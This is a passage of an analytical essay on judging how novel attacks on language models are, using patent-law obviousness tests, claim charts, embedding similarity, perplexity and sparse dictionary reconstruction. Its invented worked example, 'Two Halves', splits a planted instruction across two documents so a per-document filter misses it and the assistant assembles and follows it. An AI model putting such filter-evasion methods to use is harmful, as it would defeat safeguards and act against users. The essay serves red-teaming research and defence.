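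The EPO's *Obvious combination of features?* gives simpler examples. A mincing machine next to a sausage-filling machine is an aggregation, because each does its usual job. A painkiller mixed with a tranquilliser is a true combination if the tranquilliser, which has no painkilling effect of its own, unpredictably strengthens the painkiller. Under the European case law reproduced in xepc.eu's *Existence of a combination invention*, there is no synergy if two features have the same kind of effect and the effects merely add up, even though the total effect is larger.

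Researchers can measure whether combining two attack tricks makes them more effective. Suppose one trick gets past a safety filter on 20% of test requests and another on 30%. An attacker who tries each trick separately, once on every request, can succeed on at most 50% of them, and on fewer if some requests are vulnerable to both. If one prompt that contains both tricks succeeds on 80%, combining them must make them more effective. If it succeeds on 45%, each trick may simply be working independently.

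An interaction is evidence against obviousness only if it was hard to foresee. For example, anyone would expect disguising a request and telling the model how to read the disguise to work better together than apart.

### Hindsight

Any successful attack looks easier to invent once somebody has explained it. The EPO's *"Ex post facto" analysis* warns examiners that, in hindsight, they can often get from something known to the invention by a series of apparently easy steps. The search makes this worse, because the examiner chose the documents with the finished invention in mind. For the inventor, those documents were scattered among thousands of others, with nothing to show that they belonged together.

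In 2022 IPKat's *EPO Board of Appeal dismisses step-by-step inventive step attack* reported a decision against a company that had argued in this way. The board rejected the argument that a skilled person would have reached the invention through a series of obvious steps, and another that combined a large number of earlier disclosures. According to the EPO's *Combining pieces of prior art*, it may be a sign of inventiveness if an examiner has to add more than one source to the closest one. A sceptic who needs six papers to account for an attack therefore has a weaker case than one who needs two.

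The main protection against hindsight is to demand a reason for combining the sources, and that reason must have existed before the cut-off date. The EPO's *Combination of documents* explains that European boards let examiners combine documents only if a skilled person would have found it obvious to do so when the applicant filed. American law is more flexible about where the reason comes from, accepting a market need or general background knowledge, but the 2024 USPTO guidance requires examiners to spell the reason out and support it with evidence rather than merely invoke "common sense".

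This requirement may still be too weak for attacks. American courts accept very general reasons, such as wanting a device to use less energy, if the examiner explains how they apply. Attackers always want a higher success rate, and that reason alone would justify combining any known techniques. The assessor should ask for a reason to combine these particular parts, such as a published weakness in one part that another fixes.

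A small experiment can also help test whether the attack was obvious. A reviewer can give the problem to a few practitioners who haven't seen the attack, along with a pile of earlier papers that includes the relevant ones and many others, and ask which combinations they would try first and what they would expect to happen. If several propose the attack, the charge of obviousness no longer rests only on hindsight. The charge is weaker if nobody does, though a handful of people is a small sample.

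### Where the comparison with patents fails

Patent law determines who may own an idea, but a defender needs to know whether existing defences will stop an attack. An obvious attack may be more urgent than a non-obvious one, because criminals will probably also try what any competent practitioner would have tried.

Predictability is also a less reliable guide to obviousness for attacks than for car parts. A sensor added to a pedal works as expected, but in *Claudini* the same borrowed trick gave very different errors with two base methods. If every surprising success rate counted as an unexpected result, almost any combination that worked would count as non-obvious. It is better to ask whether a skilled person would have expected the attack to work at all, and why, than whether they could have predicted its success rate.

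Patent applicants write their own claims, and examiners hold them to the wording. Attack papers rarely contain such carefully worded claims, so the assessor usually has to write the rows of the claim chart and can bias the result unintentionally. Sending the rows to the attack's inventors before filling in the other columns is an easy precaution. Patent law also relies on what was available to the public, but bounty programmes and AI companies hold many attacks they have never published, so "new" can only mean new to the public.

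The skilled person is the hardest part of the patent test to apply to adversarial attacks. The field is young and its practitioners range from amateurs to specialists in optimisation, so it isn't clear whose knowledge counts as ordinary. AI agents add to the difficulty because they can run hundreds of combinations that a person would never have tried. In 2024 the USPTO expressly left open how AI affects judgements of obviousness.

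### How far experts agree

Overall scores for novelty are unreliable even when experts give them. Liu and colleagues analysed ratings of 98 research ideas, which several experts scored independently on a ten-point scale. Pairs of experts gave the same idea the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time, with an average difference of 1.80 points. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.236 or 0.258, depending on how it treats the gaps between scores.

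A 7 from one expert is therefore weak evidence that an idea is newer than one another expert scored 5. Narrower questions may help. Annotators for Bhushan and colleagues agreed with each other much more when sorting attempts into Boden's kinds of creativity, though they had defined labels and were judging different material.

Automatic judges haven't removed the problem. The best one in the comparison, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.425 with the experts' average scores, where 1 would be perfect. Liu and colleagues' method reached 0.37, which they consider close to the limit set by the experts' disagreement. The limit is probably higher, because the average of several experts' scores is more reliable than one expert's score. With three experts per idea and an individual agreement of 0.25, the reliability of their average is (3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5. A perfect judge could then reach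 a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.7.

At least two people should therefore fill in the chart separately, and the verdict should include any row they still disagree on after discussing their answers.

### A worked chart

Suppose a paper dated 1 June 2026 presents an attack called Two Halves. The attacker wants an assistant that summarises a user's documents to include an advertisement in the summary. A filter checks each document for planted instructions, so the attacker splits the instruction between two documents so that neither half looks suspicious. The assistant combines the halves and follows the instruction. With the filter on, the attack works in 62 of 100 trials, compared with 4 of 100 for an undivided instruction.

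The search finds three relevant sources, which, like the attack, are invented for this example. In Paper A, an instruction planted in a single document puts advertisements into summaries. In Paper B, a chatbot user splits a forbidden request across two messages, which gets it past a filter that checks each message separately, and then asks the chatbot to combine them. The third source is the document filter's manual, which mentions that the filter never compares documents.

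| Claim | Two Halves | Closest earlier source | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An advertisement in the user's summary | Paper A: the same | Old |
| Access | The attacker can only plant text in documents | Paper A: the same | Old |
| Method | Divides the instruction between two documents; the assistant assembles it unasked | Paper B: divides a request between messages, but the user asks for assembly | Division old; no source found for unasked assembly |
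| Effect | Gets past a filter that checks documents separately, in 62 of 100 trials | Paper B: gets past a filter that checks messages separately | Same kind of effect; success rate not predicted |

No single source anticipates the attack. Paper A lacks the division, and Paper B lacks the planted text, the advertisement and the unasked assembly.

Obviousness is harder to judge. The manual gave a specific reason to try Paper B's trick on documents before the cut-off date. But in Paper B somebody asked the chatbot to put the pieces together, which nobody does in Two Halves. A skilled person might well have expected the assistant to summarise the two harmless fragments without combining them.

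It would be a mistake to call the attack "75% old" because most of the rows have a match. The rows aren't equally important, and the assessor could change the percentage by splitting one of them. The verdict should instead say which parts are old, which are not, and what the search covered:

> We compared Two Halves with papers, public code and product manuals available before 1 June 2026. No single source we found contains the whole attack. Paper A describes an attack with the same goal and access. Paper B divides text to get past a filter that checks the pieces separately, and the filter's manual gave a reason to try this on documents. We found no earlier attack in which the assistant assembles the pieces without being asked, so we do not class this attack as a recombination. The two assessors disagreed about whether a skilled person would have expected it to work.

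An experiment could still change this verdict by showing that assistants routinely join fragments from different documents when nobody has attacked them. Joining them unasked would then be ordinary behavior, much like the unmentioned chemistry of the skin drug. The inventors would have only combined a known way of dividing text with a known way of planting it, and Two Halves would be a recombination.

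## What text similarity and embedding distance can show

An assessor can read three sources for Two Halves in an afternoon, but not the thousands of texts searched to find them. Software can rank those texts by similarity to the new attack, which helps the assessor decide what to read first. It is much harder to tell from the scores whether the attack is new.

### Scoring similarity

The simplest scores count shared words. One such score counts a word as shared if it belongs to a run of at least three words found in both texts. If "before" is changed to "after" in "Please print the report before the meeting starts", seven of the eight words are still shared, although the new sentence asks for something different. "Could I have a paper copy of that document ahead of our session?" makes the same request as the original but shares no words with it. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues,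 2026), a study of creative writing by chatbots, uses a version of this score for longer texts, averaging the results for runs of 5 to 12 words.

Embeddings cope better with paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

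cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting this result from 1 gives a distance.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a new attack has the embedding (4, 3) and the archive holds three known attacks. All four vectors have length 5.

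| Known attack | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the new attack | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 | 1.00 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.04 and the mean distance is 0.48. If A is the same attack, averaging in two irrelevant attacks obscures the match. The nearest-neighbour distance fits the definition of newness better, because one match in the prior art makes an attack old. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the novelty of a model's text as the smallest cosine distance between that text and anything in the model's training data.

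A page of random characters would be far from every known attack, and Davydov and colleagues warn that nonsense is trivially novel by their measure. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that solve engineering problems, avoids this by giving a novelty of zero to any solution that doesn't work. Assessors should likewise score novelty only for attacks that succeed.

But a solution can work without being relevant, as the solutions to the wrong competition showed. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small models to be ignorant of a topic and found that the models' ideas about it scored higher for creativity and lay farther out in embedding space. The distances alone would be weak evidence of creativity, because off-topic ideas would also lie far out.

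### Near or far, same or different

Distance between texts and difference between techniques can come apart in both directions.

| | Same technique | Different technique |
|---|---|---|
| **Near in the embedding** | A known prompt with a few words changed | One hostile sentence, typed by a user in one attack and planted in a document in the other |
| **Far in the embedding** | The same kind of role play in a short English prompt and a long Korean one | A role-play prompt and a string of gibberish |

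The planted sentence is an extreme case, because the two texts are identical and their distance is zero, yet the attacker's access and the defences differ. More often, two prompts share a subject and differ only in the word or line that makes one of them work. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so such a small edit may barely change them.

Embedding distance can miss differences that appear late in long prompts. One of the three embedding models that Chen, He and colleagues compared reads only the first 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, so two prompts that first differ after that point would get identical embeddings. Davydov and colleagues add that retrieval systems tend to favour short documents and information near the beginning.

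Embeddings usually keep a plain paraphrase close to the original. But attackers also change a prompt's language, length, format and subject, any of which can move the embedding while the technique stays the same. Bhushan and colleagues reduced a similar problem by having a language model summarise every solution, human or AI, with the same instructions before embedding it. An assessor could do this with attacks by embedding a description of each technique instead of the raw prompt. If the description leaves out the one new element of an attack, the embedding will not capture it either.

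Chen, He and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates wording from effect. They wanted ten standing instructions that would make a chatbot's answers more varied and original, so they had a model write 640 candidates. From these they selected one set of instructions whose embeddings were far apart and another set that made the chatbot respond differently. An AI judge then rated the answers.

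| How they chose the ten instructions | Good and novel answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Good and novel answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote only ten and used them all | 35.5% | 60.9% |
| Most distant embeddings, from 640 | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Most different responses, from 640 | 51.5% | 65.8% |

For Llama, choosing instructions by embedding distance gave worse results than using the first ten. Embedding distance may be just as poor a guide to whether two attack prompts have different effects, because people also value attacks for what they do to a model, though the instructions tested here were not attacks.

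### Similar in what respect?

All such scores are open to an objection that Nelson Goodman raised in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports his argument that calling A similar to B is meaningless without saying in what respects. In Goodman's example, a bystander at an airport may group luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. Prompts can be alike in topic, tone, target or mechanism, and a new attack may have a different nearest neighbour in each respect.

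Satosi Watanabe stated the objection mathematically in 1969. His argument can be illustrated with three texts: two rewordings of one jailbreak and a cake recipe. Every possible group of these texts counts as a property that its members share, which gives eight groups, including the empty one. The two jailbreaks appear together in two groups, the one with just those two and the one with all three texts. Each jailbreak also appears with the recipe in two groups. With *n* texts, any pair shares 2^(*n*−2) groups, because each of the other *n* − 2 texts can be in or out. If all properties count equally, the jailbreaks are no more similar to each other than either is to the recipe. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by the same reasoning, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

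The solution is to give some properties more weight than others. An embedding model does this, so it would place the two jailbreaks close together and the recipe farther away. But it learns this weighting in training, usually on general tasks such as matching questions to documents, and its developers did not choose the weighting to distinguish attack techniques.

Goodman's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an unexplained score, but it doesn't make similarity useless. Decock and Douven reach much the same conclusion in *Similarity After Goodman* (2011), partly by drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky. In Tversky's account, similarity increases with the features two things share and decreases with those only one has, and the weights can vary. For attacks, the purpose of the comparison can set the weights. A defender choosing a filter should weight mechanism and access heavily,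 and topic very little.

Tversky's account also allows one item to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first, which suits questions about novelty. Suppose one attack uses role play and another combines role play with disguised text. The combination adds a new part if the simple attack came first, but the simple attack adds nothing new if it came second. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish these cases.

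After choosing the respects in which to compare attacks, an assessor still has to check whether a particular score tracks them. People's impressions of similarity aren't enough to show this. Medin and colleagues cite an earlier argument that similarity is at least as much a result of grouping things together as a reason for it. An assessor who already thinks of two attacks as "basically GCG" will probably find them similar. A fairer test is to have people label attacks by technique without seeing the scores, then check how well the scores predict the labels.

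### How well the scores match people's judgements

Bhushan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 300 competition attempts, which their annotators had rated for how new each one was to the person who made it. The table shows how closely each automatic method's ranking matched the annotators', where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
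|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.637 |
| Distance to the average of earlier embeddings | 0.589 |
| Weakest of the five AI judges | 0.544 |
| Share of concepts not seen in earlier attempts | 0.508 |
| Mean distance to earlier attempts | 0.503 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did better than mean distance, as the small example suggests, and better than the weakest judge. A more elaborate distance, based on how hard it is to insert an attempt into a network of similar ones, had a correlation of −0.329, meaning that it tended to give lower scores to the attempts that people considered newer. Nobody would have known this without the labels.

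GPT-5 had an advantage over the embeddings because it received the annotators' rubric, which explained what kinds of change counted as new, or in Goodman's terms, the respects in which to compare attacks. When Bhushan and colleagues removed the examples from GPT-5's instructions, its correlation fell to 0.684. The gap between GPT-5 and the nearest neighbour is also somewhat uncertain, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

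These figures may be too optimistic for attacks. A run contained at most ten attempts at one task, whereas the prior art on attacks contains thousands of texts with different goals. When Bhushan and colleagues compared an attempt with human solutions, they used distance only to retrieve the nearest solutions and then had GPT-5 judge the attempt against those.

Chen, He and colleagues had much more data, scoring 58,090 responses from three chatbots across four sets of tasks and five ways of generating text. An AI judge and an embedding model each measured the novelty of every response against the same ten ordinary answers to its prompt. How well the two measures agreed depended on what they were comparing.

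| What is compared | Judge and embedding | Judge and word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for each combination of model, tasks and method | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Single responses across all prompts | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| The ten responses to one prompt by one method | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The scores mostly agree about which methods and prompts lead to unusual answers, but agree much less about which of ten answers to the same prompt is the most unusual. Some of the agreement in the upper rows is expected, because one of the five methods was the ordinary sampling that produced the reference answers. Leaving out that method lowers the figure for single responses from 0.79 to 0.70.

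Chen, He and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the disagreements, because each measure gave nearly the same results when they split the prompts into random halves. But they checked this only for averages over many responses, where most of the noise in single scores cancels out, so noise could still account for part of the 0.38. Whatever the cause, the bottom row is the relevant one for an assessor with a single attack, who is trying to tell it apart from others with the same aim. Embedding distances can give decent support to the claim that one collection of attacks is more original on average than another, but not to the claim that a particular attack is new.

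Using several embedding models doesn't help much. The three in this study correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.94 on single responses, but they may agree because they share the same weaknesses.

### Perplexity and new strategies

Some researchers use perplexity to measure how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each next token a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

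In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use perplexity to argue that their system finds new attacks. They train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to get past the defender, and both improve together. The original model's perplexity was 20.00 on attacks from one version of the trained attacker and 24.74 on attacks from another, compared with a baseline of 8.62. Liu, Jiang and colleagues call this "strong evidence of novelty".

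The rise in perplexity is weak evidence of new tactics, partly because the paper is inconsistent about the baseline. The main text attributes the baseline of 8.62 to an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix attributes it to the original model's own attacks. If the appendix is right, the baseline was bound to be low, since a model usually assigns low perplexity to text it has just produced. Almost any training that changes how the attacker writes would then raise the perplexity, even if its tactics stayed the same.

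Rare names, spelling mistakes and an old-fashioned style can make a text more surprising without changing the attack. A fresh string of GCG gibberish would have very high perplexity, but the technique dates from 2023. Someone can also explain a completely new idea in ordinary, predictable sentences. Since the comparison is with the original model, high perplexity would at best suggest that an attack was new to its maker.

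The paper's analysis of tactics suggests that the self-play attacker's attacks aren't new. GPT-4o assigned each of about 250 attacks to one of 35 tactics published in an earlier paper, and just five of these tactics account for 99.2% of the attacks. No tactic made up more than 30% of the total, whereas the attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the self-play attacks are more varied, but it doesn't show that any of their tactics are new. The analysis can't rule out new strategies either, because GPT-4o had to choose a tactic from the list and would have labeled a new one as an existing one.

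A better test would be to write examples of the published tactics in the trained attacker's style and measure the original model's perplexity on them. If they also scored around 25, the attacker's style would explain the high figures, rather than its strategy.

### What one match is worth

Similarity scores are easier to interpret after calibration, which means measuring how often pairs of attacks known to use the same technique, and pairs known to use different ones, reach a given score. For example, after experts label some pairs, an assessor might find that 80% of the same-technique pairs and 20% of the different-technique pairs pass a chosen threshold.

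If 100 of 1,000 new pairs (10%) share a technique, 80 of those will pass the threshold, along with 180 of the 900 pairs that don't share one. A pair that passes therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of sharing a technique, or about 31%. That is about three times the original 10%, but a match is still more likely to be wrong than right. A failure to match is more informative here, since it lowers the probability to 20 in 740, or 2.7%.

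The probability after a match depends heavily on the starting probability. If the assessor had already read both attacks and put the chance that they shared a technique at 50%, a match would raise it to 80%. For a single match to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, same-technique pairs would have to be 81 times as likely to pass as different-technique pairs. If 80% of same-technique pairs still passed, fewer than 1% of different-technique pairs could pass.

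These rates apply only to pairs like those the experts labelled. If all the different-technique pairs are also about different topics, the embedding will separate them easily and the threshold will look better than it is. The labelled set should therefore include many pairs that use different techniques for the same request. The assessor should choose the threshold on one part of the set and measure the rates on another. As with the claim chart, at least two people should label each pair.

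Length and subject also affect what counts as a high score. Davydov and colleagues adjust for this by dividing a text's raw similarity to the training data by the median similarity of human-written text that was not in that data, matched for length and subject where possible. They call this median a "semantic noise floor". If the raw score is 0.72 and the median is 0.60, the calibrated score is 1.2, so the text is more similar to the data than ordinary human writing. If the median were 0.80, the calibrated score would be 0.9, which would suggest the text is less similar than ordinary human writing. A calibrated score of 1 means that a text is about as close to the data as other people's writing, not that it is new. To do the same for attacks, an assessor would need prompts of similar length and subject from people who hadn't seen the archive.

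### Why everything looks older in a large archive

Searching an archive, unlike testing a single pair, means making thousands of comparisons and keeping the best, so even a strict threshold will produce some false matches. If each unrelated item has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* unrelated items passes is 1 − 0.999^*N*.

| Unrelated items in the archive | Chance of at least one false match |
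|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,521 (as many attacks as the Palo Alto Networks audit found) | 92% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Keeping the chance of at least one false match below 5% across 1,000 items would require a false-match rate of about 0.005% per item. This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but real archives contain many near-copies that tend to match or miss together, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower.

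A match found by searching a large archive is weaker evidence of a shared technique than a match with one attack chosen in advance. Suppose 80% of pairs that share a technique pass a strict similarity threshold, as do 0.1% of pairs that use different techniques. If the assessor chose one earlier attack in advance, with a 10% chance that it shared the technique, a match would raise that chance to 99%. Suppose instead that the assessor searches an archive of 1,000 attacks, with a 10% chance that exactly one of them shares the technique and a 90% chance that none does. The search would return at least one match 93% of the time if the archive contained such an attack and 63% of the time if it didn't, so finding a match would raise the probability that it does from 10% to only 14%.

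Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem even without a threshold, because adding a text to the archive can only reduce that distance or leave it unchanged. In the extreme case, the definition used by Zhang and colleagues gives infinite novelty to any working solution when none was known before. Chen, He and colleagues found that scores from different rounds of their search were not comparable, because each round added a reference. An attack that scored 0.30 against the 2023 archive wasn't necessarily more original than one that scores 0.20 against today's much larger archive.

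Nearest-neighbour distances fall as an archive grows, partly because a larger archive contains more prior art and partly by chance. To separate the two, the assessor can compare prompts known to be unrelated with the same archive. If the new attack's nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.12, and 30 out of 100 unrelated prompts have a neighbour at least that close, then 0.12 is not unusual. To compare years, the assessor can draw random samples of equal size from each year's archive and measure distances within those samples. The few closest texts should still go into the claim chart, whatever their scores.

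## Rebuilding an attack from known parts

A nearest-neighbour search compares a new attack with known attacks one at a time, so it can fail to recognise a mixture of several. For example, a prompt that contains only role play and disguised text may be far from every archived attack that uses just one of those techniques. An assessor can instead try to rebuild the new attack from several known parts. The hypothesis behind this test is that later attacks are sparse mixtures of earlier ones, meaning that a weighted sum of a few known parts closely approximates each later attack.

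The mathematics comes largely from signal processing. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain that JPEG compression treats an image as a sum of standard wave patterns and drops the patterns with very small weights. Kasiviswanathan, Melville and colleagues (2011) used the same idea in *Emerging Topic Detection using Dictionary Learning* to find new topics in news stories and tweets. They built a dictionary from earlier documents, then tried to rebuild each new document from a few of the dictionary's entries. If the rebuilt version was a poor match or needed large weights, they marked the document as new.

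A follow-up paper, *Online ℓ1-Dictionary Learning with Application to Novel Document Detection* (Kasiviswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2012), reports that this approach did better than a nearest-neighbour method. But it counted a document as new if its main topic had not appeared before, and a new topic is much easier to spot in a text than a new technique.

### Setting up the test

For attacks, the test has five steps:

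1. Describe every attack in a few sentences, following the same instructions each time.
2. Choose a cut-off date that separates the earlier attacks from the later ones.
3. Turn each description into an embedding, subtract the average embedding of the earlier attacks, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Build a dictionary *D* from the earlier attacks only.
5. For each later attack *x*, find the weights *z* that solve the problem below.

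min ‖*x* − *Dz*‖², with at most *k* non-zero weights in *z*

Here *D* is a table with one atom in each column, and *z* lists one weight per atom, so *Dz* is a weighted sum of atoms. The double bars stand for length, so the solution is the mixture closest to *x*. The limit *k* keeps the mixture sparse by capping how many atoms it can use. The assessor should choose *k* before seeing any scores, because allowing another atom can never make the best fit worse.

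Subtracting the average matters because the descriptions are all about attacks on AI systems and so have a lot in common. If the common part made up 80% of every embedding's squared length, one atom pointing in that direction would explain 80% of any attack, new or old. According to *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), SpLiCE centres and rescales its dictionary to rebuild embeddings from the embeddings of ordinary words.

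An assessor could follow SpLiCE and use one atom for each named technique. Or they could use dictionary learning, in which software searches for the atoms that best rebuild the earlier attacks, often by adjusting the weights and the atoms in turn. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small neural network to find such atoms in the internal activity of language models. They assumed that each pattern of activity is a sum of a few hidden parts, and the test for attacks needs a similar assumption.

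Learned atoms should fit the earlier attacks better than named atoms do, but they come without names. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out that labelling them precisely is a separate problem. An atom labelled "role play" may also contain traces of flattery and fake documents.

SpLiCE and the topic detector forbid negative weights, and a test for attacks probably should too, because it's hard to know what "role play minus 0.4 of flattery" would mean. According to *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025), embeddings that point in opposite directions may represent the negation of an idea or merely dissimilar inputs.

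### Matching pursuit, step by step

Trying every possible mixture is impractical. With 500 atoms and a limit of five, there are about 255 billion sets to check. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which Tropp (2004) analyses in *Greed is Good*, avoids this by choosing one atom at a time.

OMP tracks the residual, the part of the attack that the mixture doesn't yet reproduce. At the start, this is the whole attack. The software compares the residual with every atom, using the sum of products from the cosine formula. The atom with the largest total, ignoring minus signs, joins the mixture. If the assessor forbids negative weights, only positive totals count. The software then recalculates the weights of all the atoms chosen so far to bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the attack. Subtracting this sum from the attack gives a new residual, and the process repeats until the mixture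 contains *k* atoms or the residual is small enough. Five rounds with 500 atoms take at most 2,500 comparisons.

Researchers in several fields have reinvented orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). The first signal-processing papers on it appeared around 1993, but Tropp traces it to a paper from 1989. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, statisticians had used a method of the same kind, called "forward stepwise regression", since at least the 1960s.

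In a small example, the two atoms are A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and a later attack is *x* = (0.7, 0.7, 0.14).

| Round | Atom added | Reconstruction | Residual | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) | 0% |
| 1 | A (tied with B) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0.14) | 49% |
| 2 | B | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | (0, 0, 0.14) | 98% |

The last column shows the explained variance, which for a single attack with a centred embedding is one minus the ratio of the residual's squared length to the attack's. The attack's squared length is 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.0196 = 0.9996 and the final residual's is 0.0196, so the two atoms explain 98%. A third round would explain nothing more, because the residual is orthogonal to both atoms.

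Researchers usually report one figure for a whole data set. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides the average squared length of the residuals by the average squared distance of the data from their mean, then subtracts the result from one. A single figure can hide the attack an assessor is looking for. If a dictionary explains 98% of each of 99 attacks but only 20% of the hundredth, and all the attacks vary equally, the overall figure is still 97.2%. The assessor should therefore look at each attack's score separately.

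### What the missing 2% can contain

Suppose the attack in the example is Two Halves, the invented attack that divides an instruction between two documents. Atom A stands for planting an instruction in a document, and atom B for dividing text to get past a filter. The third number then represents the assistant joining the halves without being asked. The attack can't work without this element, and the claim chart lists no earlier source for it, yet it accounts for only 2% of the variance in the reconstruction. Real embeddings don't reserve one number for each idea, but the arithmetic works the same way.

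The size of a residual doesn't show how much the attack depends on what is missing. A car without its ignition key is nearly complete, but it won't start. Some researchers even treat the residual as the interesting part. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) rebuilds the embedding of a target concept from those of other concepts, called distractors, and keeps the residual as what is unique to the target.

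An assessor can investigate a residual by deleting one phrase at a time from the description and recalculating it. If the residual almost vanishes when the phrase about joining the halves is deleted, it came mostly from how the halves are joined.

A large residual can also have a trivial cause, such as an unusual subject or a new product name. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues had to allow for this in news coverage. Reports on the Olympics keep mentioning new athletes, so they contain words that the dictionary lacks even though the topic is old. The researchers summed the absolute errors instead of the squared errors, which makes a few large mismatches matter less.

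### Losing the novelty in the description

The third number in the example exists only because somebody mentioned the unasked assembly. Here are two accurate descriptions of Two Halves:

> The attacker plants an instruction in a user's documents, dividing it in two to get past a filter.

The attacker splits an instruction in two to get past a filter and plants the halves in a user's documents. The assistant joins the halves and follows the instruction, although nobody asks it to.

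With the first description, the embedding might be (0.7, 0.7, 0), and the reconstruction would be perfect because the description would already have left out what was new about the attack.

This mistake is easy to make when the only terms available are terms for known attacks. Suppose a form designed before anyone had heard of prompt injection had fields only for what the user requested and how the user disguised the request. Someone filling it in for the first prompt injection would have had to describe an ordinary jailbreak, because the form had no field for an attacker who wasn't the user. A fixed list of tactics has the same effect, as when GPT-4o had to assign self-play attacks to one of 35 published tactics.

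Coined terms can cause the opposite error by making a familiar technique appear to have a large residual. They also mislead literature searches. The describer should explain what each term refers to rather than replace it with the nearest established term, which could erase a real difference. One check is to show the description to someone who hasn't seen the attack and ask how it works. If the answer would fit an older attack equally well, the description has left out whatever separates the two.

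Information from after the cut-off date can leak in at this stage too. A language model that writes the descriptions may have been trained on later papers that explain the new attack as a version of an old one. An embedding model trained on those papers may place the two attacks close together. Models trained before the cut-off avoid this problem, but they may produce worse descriptions and embeddings.

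### When an attack has more than one list of ingredients

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't always identify the parts. Suppose a dictionary contains these four atoms, all of length 1 before rounding:

| Atom | Vector |
|---|---|
| Role play | (1, 0, 0) |
| Disguised text | (0, 1, 0) |
| False urgency | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) |
| Fake document | (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) |

Suppose the new attack is (1, 1, 0), ignoring scaling. Adding role play to disguised text gives exactly this vector, but so does adding false urgency to a fake document. Both mixtures use two atoms with positive weights and explain 100% of the attack, so the embedding gives no reason to prefer either.

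The trouble comes from overlap between the atoms. Let μ, the coherence of the dictionary, be the largest cosine similarity between any two different atoms, ignoring minus signs. If a mixture of *k* atoms reproduces the attack exactly, no other mixture does so with as few atoms, provided that

*k* < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The same condition guarantees that OMP will find the mixture. In the example, role play and false urgency have a similarity of 0.5, as do three other pairs. The limit is therefore (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, so the guarantee covers only attacks made of a single atom.

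| Largest similarity between two atoms (μ) | Most atoms the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10 |

A dictionary of attacks will usually contain several kinds of role play or disguise, and the similarities between their descriptions may well be far above 0.5. It is therefore unsafe to say that an attack "consists of" role play and disguised text just because the calculation selected those atoms.

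*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) can handle more similar atoms when their weights fall off steeply. For two atoms, the usual condition requires the coherence μ to be below 1/3, but this limit rises towards 1/2 if one atom has a much larger weight than the other. So an attack with one dominant ingredient is somewhat easier to decompose than an even mixture.

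Failing the coherence condition doesn't prove that a second mixture exists. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most extreme overlap in the dictionary, so one pair of near-duplicates can make it high. Bruckstein and colleagues generated 200 random atoms of 100 numbers each, with a coherence of 0.424. The condition guaranteed recovery only for single atoms, but OMP recovered the true mixtures of up to 26 atoms. Random atoms are a favourable case, though, because unlike attack techniques, they don't come in families.

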